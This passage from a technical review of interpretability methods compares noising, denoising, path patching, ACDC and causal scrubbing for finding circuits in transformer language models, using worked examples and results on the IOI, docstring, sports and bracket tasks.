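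Denoising can also miss components that come earlier in a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising detects both the head and the neuron, but denoising detects only the neuron. The neuron's saved activation comes from a clean run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so restoring it brings back the behaviour even though the head is still corrupt. A successful denoising experiment therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, which may be much less than the whole.

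### Overdetermined causes and backup heads

The OR case is an old problem in the philosophy of causation, called overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it breaks. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither rock broke the bottle. Ablating one component at a time applies the same test to a network, so it misses both components when either is enough to produce the output.

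This can happen without a literal OR gate. Mueller describes two neurons that both push a third component towards an upper limit. If either neuron alone brings the component close to that limit, removing the other has little effect.

Researchers usually keep only components whose effect passes some threshold, so a redundant component can be left out of the circuit even if, because effects in networks are continuous, it still has a small effect. Mueller also argues that missing a few components is not harmless, because networks may store some kinds of computation more redundantly than others, which would bias the omissions.

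Backup heads are a slightly different case, which philosophers call preemption. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock hits nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Similarly, a primary component produces the behaviour, and its activity keeps the backup head from contributing.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how backup heads compensate for removed heads in the IOI circuit. Removing all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight Backup Name Movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues also removed the Name Movers while freezing the backups at their normal outputs. This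 lowered the logit difference by 0.57 more than removing the Name Movers alone, so the change in the backups had compensated for part of the loss.

Denoising may not find such backups, even though the OR example suggests it would. It copies in the activation a head had on the clean run, when the Name Movers were working. If a backup contributed nothing on that run, there is nothing to restore, and both denoising and noising miss it. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effects as an irrelevant component until someone removes the primary component. The IOI backups are not perfectly dormant, which is why denoising gives them a larger effect than noising does.

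Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by removing the Name Movers first and then ranking the other heads by how much their ablation effects have grown. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model. When they instead removed other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, this fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on disturbing the model.

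But a researcher has to know which component to remove first. With preemption this is often possible, because ordinary ablation may find the primary component. With simultaneous causes there may be no obvious place to start, and GPT-2 small's 156 components form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 triples to choose from.

### The Hydra effect, and compensation without a backup

Compensation also occurs outside IOI and GPT-2. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, and then how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect it to fall by more, since ablation also disrupts later layers that rely on the missing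 output.

Later layers were compensating for the removed one. After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

"Interpretability in the Wild", the paper that described the IOI circuit, suggested that backups might come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Chinchilla also has backups but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

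Some of this compensation happens without any other component taking over, so it is not evidence of an OR gate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. Later parts of the model often compensated, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and was sometimes more than the ablation had removed. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalization. Before producing its logits, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division scales up everything that remains. How often this happens also depends on the replacement value. Among the tokens where one head in the small model Pythia-160M contributed most, the scaling up happened on 91% under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation.

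Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that backups don't switch on at all. On their account, certain later components always oppose an earlier component's signal in proportion to its strength, so ablating the earlier component only removes the signal they were opposing.

A small example shows why this matters for noising and denoising. Suppose a Name Mover writes 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt one. A second head independently reads the name from the sentence, also as 1 or 0, subtracts what the Name Mover wrote, and outputs 0.7 times the difference.

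- On the clean prompt, the second head outputs 0.7 × (1 − 1) = 0, so it looks dormant. The total is 1.
- Noising the Name Mover makes the second head output 0.7 × (1 − 0) = 0.7. The total falls by 0.3.
- On the corrupt prompt, both heads output 0.
- Denoising the Name Mover makes the second head output 0.7 × (0 − 1) = −0.7. The total rises from 0 to 0.3.

The second head behaves just like a backup that repairs 70% of the damage. But noising and denoising the Name Mover have equal effects, whereas in an OR gate noising would have an effect of 0 and denoising an effect of 1. Compensation alone is therefore not evidence of an OR gate.

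Ahmad and colleagues tested their account on true-or-false questions in four models by weakening the earlier signal in steps. A component that switches on should do little at first and then jump, while one that always opposes the signal should change in a straight line. Of 81 later components (mostly single neurons or similar directions), 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, all opposing the Name Movers' signal.

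*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from unablated models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just written. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this correction can't explain the IOI backups.

There is good evidence for standing opposition, but it probably doesn't fully explain the IOI results. A perfectly linear system would have no interaction, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a clearly negative interaction for the backups. The responses may be nearly linear but still curved enough that noising and denoising give different results.

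### Using the disagreement to label edges

Chen and colleagues treat the disagreement as information about how a circuit is wired. Their method works as follows:

1. Run a circuit-finding algorithm with noising.
2. Run it again with denoising, and adjust the two circuits to have about the same number of edges.
3. Label an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did.

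They applied this to edge attribution patching, ACDC and Edge Pruning. ACDC tests edges one at a time by deleting them, and keeps those whose deletion changes the output enough. Edge Pruning learns a mask that specifies which edges to keep.

The algorithms handle an OR gate differently under noising. ACDC can delete the first edge it tests without changing the output, but deleting the second would then change it, so ACDC keeps one of the two. Which one it keeps depends on the search order. Edge Pruning also keeps one, but which one depends on the mask's starting values. Edge attribution patching scores each edge with all the others intact, so it can miss both.

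To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same component and measured the change in GPT-2 small's output on IOI. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, as expected if one missing input already disables the gate. Removing one OR edge did little damage. Removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

Part of this result follows from how the edges are labelled. An OR edge is by definition one that noising didn't pick out, so removing it from a clean run should do little. The AND result is more convincing, because the labelling procedure doesn't require the second removal to add so little damage.

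The labels also fit the roles that earlier work found for the IOI heads. AND edges into a component mostly came from heads with different jobs. For example, an Induction Head received them from both Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads. OR edges mostly came from heads with the same job, such as several Induction Heads feeding one S-Inhibition Head. This is probably the best evidence that the labels capture something real, since the algorithm had no access to the heads' roles.

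#### Variation between runs

If noising keeps an arbitrary edge from each OR gate, repeated runs should return different circuits, and adding denoising should make them more alike. Chen and colleagues ran each algorithm with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. The table shows how much adding denoising reduced the average count on IOI.

| Algorithm | 100-edge circuits | 1,000-edge circuits | 5,000-edge circuits |
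|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 3.4 | 21.8 | 127 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.6 | 4.7 | 14.5 |
| Edge Pruning | 8.4 | 89.6 | 509.5 |

The falls follow the predicted pattern, with the smallest for the algorithm that doesn't choose arbitrarily between OR edges. But they are modest. Two 1,000-edge circuits can differ on up to 2,000 edges, so a fall of 89.6 is about 4% of the possible range, and ACDC's fall is about 1%.

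Recovering missing OR edges may not be the only reason for the improvement. For Edge Pruning, the combined circuit comes from averaging two separately trained masks, and averaging usually reduces random variation, whatever is being measured. Comparing the combined circuits with an average of two noising runs would show how much of the improvement depends on denoising.

#### Faithfulness and completeness

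The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone, and both were more faithful than circuits from denoising alone. With edge attribution patching, however, the noising circuits were clearly less faithful than the combined ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a general gain in faithfulness, it is hard to show that their circuits are better.

Their theory predicts this result, because a faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, and most noising methods already find one.

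The extra OR edges matter when researchers remove the circuit and keep the rest of the model. If the circuit contains only one edge of an OR gate, the other edge remains in the model and the behaviour persists. Removing the combined circuits did noticeably more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising, which is good evidence that noising missed working parts of the mechanism.

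### Should the two circuits be the same size?

The labels depend on how many edges each run keeps. Chen and colleagues compared a 100-edge noising circuit for IOI with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. When the denoising circuit was too small, it left out ADDER edges that noising had found, and the method mislabelled them as AND. When it was too large, it included ADDER edges that noising had left out, and the method mislabelled them as OR. They judged the errors acceptable when the two circuits were about the same size and made matching sizes a rule.

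The noising circuit contains the AND and ADDER edges, and the denoising circuit contains the OR and ADDER edges. That rule therefore assumes that there are exactly as many AND edges as OR edges, because otherwise the circuits couldn't be the same size. There is no apparent reason for these numbers to be equal in a transformer.

Suppose a circuit really has 40 AND edges, 10 OR edges and 50 ADDER edges. Noising should return 90 edges and denoising 60. If a researcher limits both circuits to 60, noising has to drop 30 edges. If these are its weakest ADDER edges, only denoising will find them:

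| Label | True number | Number after limiting both circuits to 60 edges |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 40 | 40 |
| OR | 10 | 40 |
| ADDER | 50 | 20 |

Three quarters of the OR labels would then be wrong. Expanding both circuits to 90 edges doesn't solve the problem, because it would add 30 edges to the denoising circuit without good reason.

The counts also vary with the search algorithm. ACDC returned similar numbers of all three types, while Edge Pruning returned far more ADDER edges than AND or OR edges. Since the model was the same, we can't treat these proportions as facts about GPT-2. It would be safer to report each edge's noising and denoising effects and label only the edges where the two effects differ by a large amount.

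### What the gap can reveal about structure

Even an exact measurement of the gap describes a component only on the prompts used. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by their noising effects and again by their denoising effects, then correlated the rankings. For IOI, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupt prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15. On a grammar task where the prompts differed by one singular or plural word, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996.

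Interactions are small when the two prompts produce similar activations, because a curved function is nearly straight over a short distance. The same head could therefore look like part of an AND gate with one corrupt prompt and part of an ADDER with another. This makes agreement between noising and denoising on very similar prompts weak evidence that components contribute independently.

Compiled models with known circuits don't help much in checking this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found virtually no interaction in 99 of the 129 Tracr programs they examined, so noising and denoising would agree on nearly everything in those 99.

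A large gap under exact patching means that the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. A positive gap suggests that the component is needed together with others, and a negative gap suggests redundancy. But the gap doesn't show which other components are involved, because noising and denoising change the state of everything else at once. Finding the partner requires patching both components together.

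Noising and denoising can both miss a component that matters, leaving no disagreement to investigate. Suppose the output requires (A OR B) AND D. Noising A has no effect because B still satisfies the OR, and denoising A has no effect because D is still corrupt. Noising A and B together would reveal A's role, as would denoising A and D together, but a researcher would first need some reason to try those pairs.

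## Ablating components, edges, paths or token positions

In most of the experiments so far, researchers replaced a component's output for every later component that uses it. They can also replace it for only one of those components, along one path through the model, or at only some token positions. These narrower tests can give different results from the broad one, even with the same prompts and replacement values.

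### One output, two readers

Suppose component A writes 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt prompt. B copies A. C reads A and B and writes 2A − B, and the model's output is B + C. On the clean prompt all three components write 1, so the output is 2. The table shows what happens when an experimenter sends B's corrupt value to C, the output, or both.

| Readers that get B's corrupt value | B as the output reads it | B as C reads it | C writes | Output |
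|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both (B's whole output) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The output only (one edge) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C only (one edge) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Replacing B's whole output leaves the final output unchanged, because C exactly offsets the loss. Replacing B's output on only one edge changes the final output by 1, up for one edge and down for the other. A search over components would therefore leave B out of the circuit, while a search over edges would keep both of its outgoing edges.

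Ablating a path is more specific than ablating an edge. If experimenters replace A's value on the edge to B, B sends 0 to both C and the output, and the output stays at 2. If they replace it only along the path from A through B to the output, C still receives B's clean value, and the output falls to 1.

### Path patching

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give a general procedure for testing a claim that only certain paths matter:

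1. Draw the model as a graph and list the paths from input to output that supposedly matter.
2. Copy every component that has several readers, so that each reader has its own copy. Repeat this back to the input, until every path starts from its own copy of the prompt.
3. Feed the original prompt to the paths on the list and a counterfactual prompt to all the others.
4. Measure how far the output moves from the full model's output.

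Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the residual stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. To test the claim that the second layer makes no use of the first layer's output, they put the counterfactual x′ in just one of those places:

f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x) + x

If the claim is right, the output should stay the same. Patching the whole of f₀ couldn't test this, because it would also change the second f₀ term, which goes straight to the output.

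They compute a score by averaging the change in output over many pairs of prompts and dividing it by the average change when every path gets the counterfactual. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives the proportion explained. They recommend measuring the size of the change on each prompt before averaging, so that overshooting on one prompt doesn't cancel undershooting on another.

All the unimportant paths take their values from the same counterfactual prompt. Suppose three components compute the same thing and a later one averages them. With one shared prompt, the average is a value the model could produce, but if each component's value came from a different prompt, the average would be a blend that may never occur. Sharing a prompt also means that paths that cancel out count as unimportant when patched together, as the two paths through B would in the example above. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues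 accept treating such paths as unimportant, but only for the prompts tested, since the same paths may not cancel on others.

They applied the method to induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. In the simplest account, an induction head uses a Previous Token Head, as in the IOI circuit, to find what followed the current token last time, and copies it. These paths explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. The figure rose to 48.6% when the induction heads could also read the current token through other first-layer heads, and to 55.2% when they could match on up to three recent tokens. The final version also accounted for one head making tokens more likely to recur just because they had appeared before, and explained 73.5%. The first account included the right heads but omitted many of the connections between them, and a list of heads wouldn't have shown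 that these were missing.

#### Why nobody tests every path

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP block or skip it. That makes 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths. Counting token positions, or each head's query, key and value, separately would multiply this further.

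Path patching can test a huge set of paths in one experiment, so it is practical for checking an existing proposal. It isn't practical to test the paths one by one to find out which matter.

#### The one-edge version

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their IOI study, in a narrower form that tests one edge at a time. It has a sender (an attention head) and a receiver (such as the queries of the Name Movers, or the final logits):

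1. Run the model on the clean and corrupt prompts and save all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's corrupt output, holding every other head at its clean output. Save what the receiver would now read.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, giving the receiver that saved input and letting everything after it recompute.

The MLP blocks recompute in the second step, so this "edge" includes any route from sender to receiver that passes through MLPs but not through other heads. After the receiver, the change spreads by every available route, so the test doesn't isolate a full path from input to output.

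Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a proposed circuit by corrupting everything outside it and checking whether the output stayed the same. Wang and colleagues instead searched for a circuit by corrupting one edge at a time and looking for a large drop in the logit difference. They started at the logits, where they found the Name Movers, then looked for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries, where they found the S-Inhibition Heads, and continued back through the model in the same way.

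### Removing edges in turn: ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this backward search. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold τ.
2. Visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into a component, replace the value it carries with the value from a corrupt prompt, and measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced model.
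4. If the divergence rises by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.

ACDC keeps the edges it removes corrupted for the rest of the search, so each test depends on which edges it has already removed. The order of the search therefore matters. On an induction task, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by changing the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer. Wang and colleagues instead tested most edges in an otherwise intact model.

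ACDC needs one test per edge. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small, 432 more than Mahale does. The difference is three edges per attention head, probably because Conmy and colleagues include the links inside each head. That many tests is manageable, though their larger runs still took several hours.

ACDC's output depends largely on the threshold τ. With τ = 0.0575 and a simplified graph that didn't separate queries, keys and values, ACDC returned nine heads for IOI, all in the circuit found by hand. With τ at about 0.004 and the full graph, it kept 443 edges. The resulting circuit included edges between the Negative Name Movers, but also several heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't reported.

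The circuit found also depends on the output measure. When Conmy and colleagues set ACDC to maximize the logit difference, it didn't find the Negative Name Movers at any threshold. Those heads lower the logit difference, so deleting them looks like an improvement by that measure.

### Token positions

A component acts at every token position but may matter at only one. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 heads, or 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but it specifies the positions where each head matters, so it includes only 1.1% of the possible pairs of head and position.

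Automatic methods often ignore token positions and include an edge at every position or at none. This can hide structure. In the Python docstring circuit, one attention head does two different jobs at two positions. Conmy and colleagues note that ACDC's output couldn't separate these jobs because they had run it without distinguishing positions.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured two ways that ignoring token positions distorts a circuit search. They ranked edges on IOI in GPT-2 small with edge attribution patching, which scores each edge at each position.

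- Cancellation: an edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can have a total near zero. Rankings that allowed this and rankings that prevented it disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges.
- Overestimation: an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. Rankings by total effect and by largest effect disagreed on 17.5% of the top 1%.

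When they applied the same ranking method to different samples of prompts, the disagreement was only about 4%, so chance explains little of this.

Haklay and colleagues then searched for circuits that can include an edge at some token positions and not others. On the "greater than" task, these circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges, since an ordinary circuit has to include each edge at every position. Separating positions is straightforward when all prompts have the same length and layout. For other prompts, the researchers labelled stretches of text by their role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both counted as the subject.

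### Re-scoring the IOI circuit

Miller and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by re-scoring published circuits under different settings, without rerunning the searches that had produced them. They suggest that researchers using other settings might have found different circuits and so different algorithms. This is plausible, and their result on compiled Tracr models shows that it can happen. But re-scoring a fixed circuit isn't evidence for this suggestion, because it doesn't show which circuit another method would have found.

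Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of edges, but they got their published score of 87% by ablating nodes. The table shows whether each change of setting raised or lowered the score.

| Published setting | Change | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate nodes outside the circuit | Ablate edges outside the circuit | Higher |
| Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Lower |
| Keep each head only at its specified positions | Keep each head at all positions | Lower |
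| About seven prompts per sentence template in the mean | More prompts | Higher |
| Average first, then take the percentage | Take each prompt's percentage, then average | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below zero.

The node test is looser than the circuit it was meant to test, because it keeps every connection between heads in the circuit. The Previous Token Heads, for example, can still write directly to the Name Movers, although the circuit has no such edge. On IOI the node test gave the lower score, although a looser test might be expected to be easier to pass. By contrast, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points on their copying task.

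Keeping heads intact at all positions is also a looser test, and it lowered the score too. So the parts of the model that the stricter tests remove seem, on balance, to reduce the model's preference for the right name.

The drop from mean to resample ablation was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. Variengien, one of Wang's co-authors, had already found that a causal scrubbing test didn't match the 87%. He attributed the mismatch to resampling being more destructive than mean ablation and to the test selecting paths rather than nodes. Miller and colleagues' results support the first explanation but give less support to the second, at least for edges, because moving from nodes to edges raised the score.

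Conmy and colleagues scored their own edge-level version of the circuit and got a logit difference of 3.24, which is 79% of the full model's 4.11. They used values from corrupt prompts and ignored token positions, and both choices lowered the score in Miller and colleagues' tests. Conmy and colleagues also used only one sentence template, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

#### The order of averaging

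Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, for the circuit and for the full model, and divided one average by the other. Miller and colleagues also tried computing a percentage for each prompt and averaging the percentages.

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 2 on the second.

- Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%.
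- Taking percentages first gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%.

Averaging first gives a perfect score to a circuit that doesn't match the model on either prompt. But taking percentages first produces very large values when the full model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000%.

#### The spread between prompts

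Under node ablation with means, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores were consistently higher when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") than when it came second. So on many individual prompts the circuit didn't behave much like the model, even though its average was close.

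The most extreme percentages probably come from dividing by values near zero, but this doesn't explain all of the variation. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which circuits diverged most from the full model. They measured this by KL divergence, which doesn't require dividing by the model's logit difference. On the worst prompts, the IOI and docstring circuits failed to behave like the model, even though the prompts were ordinary examples of the task. Some of the divergence may come from the replacement values, because they used resample ablation, which tends to exaggerate damage.

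### What a score above 100% means

The IOI circuit's median score was well over 100% with edge ablation at the specified positions, so it separated the names more strongly than the full model did. Because the aim is to reproduce the model's behaviour, a score of 150% is as far off as a score of 50%.

Such a score usually means the ablation removed something that normally makes the right answer less likely, such as a head that lowers the right name's logit. It can also happen if the replacement values make the right name more likely.

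A search that rewards a high logit difference tends to produce circuits of this kind. In one early version of ACDC set up this way, the reduced model's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 during a single run, while the full model's was about 3.55. Conmy and colleagues found that some small IOI circuits could have logit differences above 15. This is one reason they prefer KL divergence, which rises when the circuit's output departs from the model's in either direction.

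### The docstring and sports circuits

The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer model without MLPs. The model reads a Python function and the start of its documentation, and has to name the function's next parameter. Heimersheim and Janiak found the circuit and specified its edges and token positions, but they tested it by resampling nodes and ignoring positions.

Miller and colleagues found that the score depended on the combination of settings. Resampling edges instead of nodes made the circuit look considerably worse, but mean-ablating edges made it look better than it had in the original test. Enforcing the specified token positions lowered the score sharply, the opposite of its effect on IOI. Heads in the circuit apparently also matter at positions that the circuit leaves out.

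Conmy and colleagues measured a similar drop for the same circuit under corrupt-prompt replacement. The full model's average logit difference was 0.48. It fell to −0.62 when they kept only the eight hand-found heads with all their connections, and to −1.6 when they kept only the 37 proposed edges. Heimersheim and Janiak had suggested those edges but had no software to test them, so the −1.6 comes from the first real test of the edges and is not a failed replication.

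The sports circuit's accuracy depended on the replacement value. In this task, the language model Pythia 2.8B is given an athlete's name and has to give the sport, which is always football, basketball or baseball. Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit and counted how often the right sport had the highest logit of the three. The circuit scored 0% with resampling and far higher with mean ablation.

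An accuracy of 0% is worse than the 33% expected from guessing. Each corrupt prompt names an athlete from a different sport, so the resampled activations push the model towards a wrong answer. Resampling the whole model also gave 0%. Mean ablation of the whole model, which doesn't substitute another athlete, gave roughly 33%.

So under resampling the circuit did no better than a fully ablated model, and the signal from the other athlete dominated every time. This doesn't refute the original study by Nanda and colleagues, who sought to locate where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have found everything needed to produce the answer.

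### Which differences have a right answer

Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit's definition should determine two of these choices. If researchers describe a circuit as a set of edges, they should test it by ablating edges, and if they specify token positions, the test should distinguish between positions. Otherwise they are scoring a larger circuit than the one they proposed. By this standard, the test that gave more than 100% is a better test of Wang and colleagues' hypothesis than the one that gave the published 87%.

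The number of prompts used to compute the mean seems to belong with these two, since anyone using mean ablation should include enough prompts that adding more barely changes the score.

It is less clear whether to average before or after dividing. Dividing the averages gives a more stable number but hides errors that go in opposite directions on different prompts, while averaging each prompt's percentage lets a few prompts dominate. The spread between prompts is more informative than either number, particularly when the measure doesn't divide by a number close to zero.

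Neither mean nor resample ablation is always the right choice, because resampling can make the circuit compete with signals for a different answer, as in the sports test, and mean ablation mostly doesn't. Researchers can make either score easier to interpret by also reporting the fully ablated model's score, as Miller and colleagues did in that test. A circuit that gets 40% of answers right has barely improved on a fully ablated model that gets 33%, but it has overcome strong competing signals if that model gets 0%.

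## Causal scrubbing: testing what a circuit computes as well as where it lies

Path patching can show that a behaviour depends only on certain components and connections, but not what those components compute. A researcher who lists the right heads but wrongly describes what they compute can still get a perfect score. Causal scrubbing also tests the description. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, introduced it in 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum.

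### How the test works

The researcher writes down the model's supposed algorithm as a small graph of steps and matches each step to a component. The test relies on the claim that if a step gives the same result on two inputs, the matching component's activations on those inputs are interchangeable. This is weaker than a claim about how the component encodes the result, which the researcher doesn't need to specify.

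In an example adapted from Redwood Research, a model takes three numbers. Component A supposedly checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether either is. Component C and the third number supposedly don't matter. One round of the test goes like this:

1. Pick a random input, say (5, 6, 7), and note the right answer. D's result here is "true".
2. Pick a random input on which D's result is also "true", say (8, 0, 4). D's activation should now be one that fits this input.
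3. Work back to A and B. On (8, 0, 4), A's result is "true" and B's is "false". Pick a random input that matches each result, say (9, 1, 2) for A and (6, 2, 5) for B.
4. Feed C, and anything else that supposedly doesn't matter, from unrelated random inputs.
5. Run the model on this mixture and compare its output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

A now receives a 9 and B a 2, instead of the original 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, D still passes on "true" and the model's output stays the same. The experimenter repeats this many times and averages the loss.

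Causal scrubbing gives different parts of the model different inputs, so the experimenter has to unroll the model into a tree of separate paths, as in path patching. Miller and colleagues left such tests out of their study because they often involve too many paths to be tractable.

The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered:

recovered = 100 × (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_model)

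L_model is the intact model's loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after all the swaps, and L_baseline is the loss when the relevant information is missing altogether, for instance after shuffling the answers between inputs.

### A component that detects even numbers

Suppose a model receives two numbers, each equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and has to classify the first as even or odd. Component A writes 1 if the first number is even and 0 if it is odd. Component B copies the second number. The output depends only on A, and the model is always right.

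Here are four hypotheses about A that all correctly treat B as irrelevant. The score is the share of the gap between chance accuracy (50%) and the model's accuracy (100%) that remains after the swaps.

| What A supposedly does | First numbers that can be swapped | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects even numbers | 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Detects multiples of 4 | 1, 2 and 3 with each other | 67% | 33% |
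| Detects numbers above 2 | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 50% | 0% |
| Stores the number itself | None | 100% | 100% |

Under the "above 2" hypothesis, when the first number is 1, A's activation comes from a 1 or a 2 with equal probability, so the model is wrong half the time. The same happens for the other three numbers.

The last row is path patching. If A simply "matters", with no claim about what it does, it has to keep everything it reads from the first number, and only B gets a random input. Path patching is the special case of causal scrubbing in which each important component supposedly passes on everything it receives along the important paths. (There is a small difference in bookkeeping. Path patching uses one counterfactual prompt for all the unimportant paths, while causal scrubbing by default draws a separate one for each component that reads from them.)

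So a researcher who thinks A detects numbers above 2 will get 100% from path patching and 0% from causal scrubbing. These results don't conflict, because the researcher has found the right component but misdescribed what it computes.

Wang and colleagues made a similar swap on IOI to test whether the S-Inhibition Heads pass on the repeated name or its position. They replaced those heads' outputs with ones from prompts that repeat a different name in the same position, and most of the logit difference remained.

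### The bracket model

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". The model was right on 99.99% of random strings. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and no bracket closes before it has opened. The researchers thought two attention heads checked the counts and a third checked the order.

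| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts, one checks the order | 88% |
| The two counting heads also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 93% |
| As above, plus where the counting heads get their information | 88% |
| As the 93% hypothesis, plus how the third head checks the order at each position | 77%, then 84% after a revision |
| Both of these additions together | 72% |

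The step from 88% to 93% came from earlier work on the same model, which suggested that the counting heads reject any string that starts with a closing bracket. The 88% figure did not show that anything was missing, because the descriptions with and without this detail agree on most strings. The step from 77% to 84% came from correcting an idealised account of how an earlier head tracks the proportion of opening brackets.

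Scores mostly fell as the hypotheses became more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. The final hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. The researchers concluded that their account was reasonable but subtly wrong in several places.

They later added a simple baseline that scores higher than the final hypothesis's 72%. The loss was 0.0003 for the intact model (100% on this scale), 4.30 with shuffled answers (0%) and 1.22 under the final hypothesis (72%). Since 26% of the strings were balanced, a model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, which is a score of 87%.

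The scrubbed model stayed very confident, so each mistake added a lot to the loss. Its accuracy was 82%, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The hypothesis still captures part of what the model does, but the 72% figure doesn't show how much.

### Induction heads, and a test of location only

The other test case was the simple account of induction heads that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later tested with path patching, also in a two-layer model without MLPs. On text where induction tends to help, the loss was 0.160 for the intact model and 0.213 (the baseline) when the induction heads were given an unrelated text.

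Under the simple account, the induction head's queries and values come straight from the tokens, and its keys come from the Previous Token Head. Tested separately, the claim about queries recovered 51% of the loss, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about values 90%. Tested together, the three claims recovered 35%.

The researchers then added connections to the hypothesis. Letting the induction heads use the average effect of the other first-layer heads raised the score to 62%, and letting them match on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Leaving several first-layer heads intact gave 91%, but that hypothesis barely specifies what those heads contribute. Three of them mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token, which should have the same effect as attending to the current token. When the researchers tested this narrower claim instead of leaving the heads intact, the score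 was 86%.

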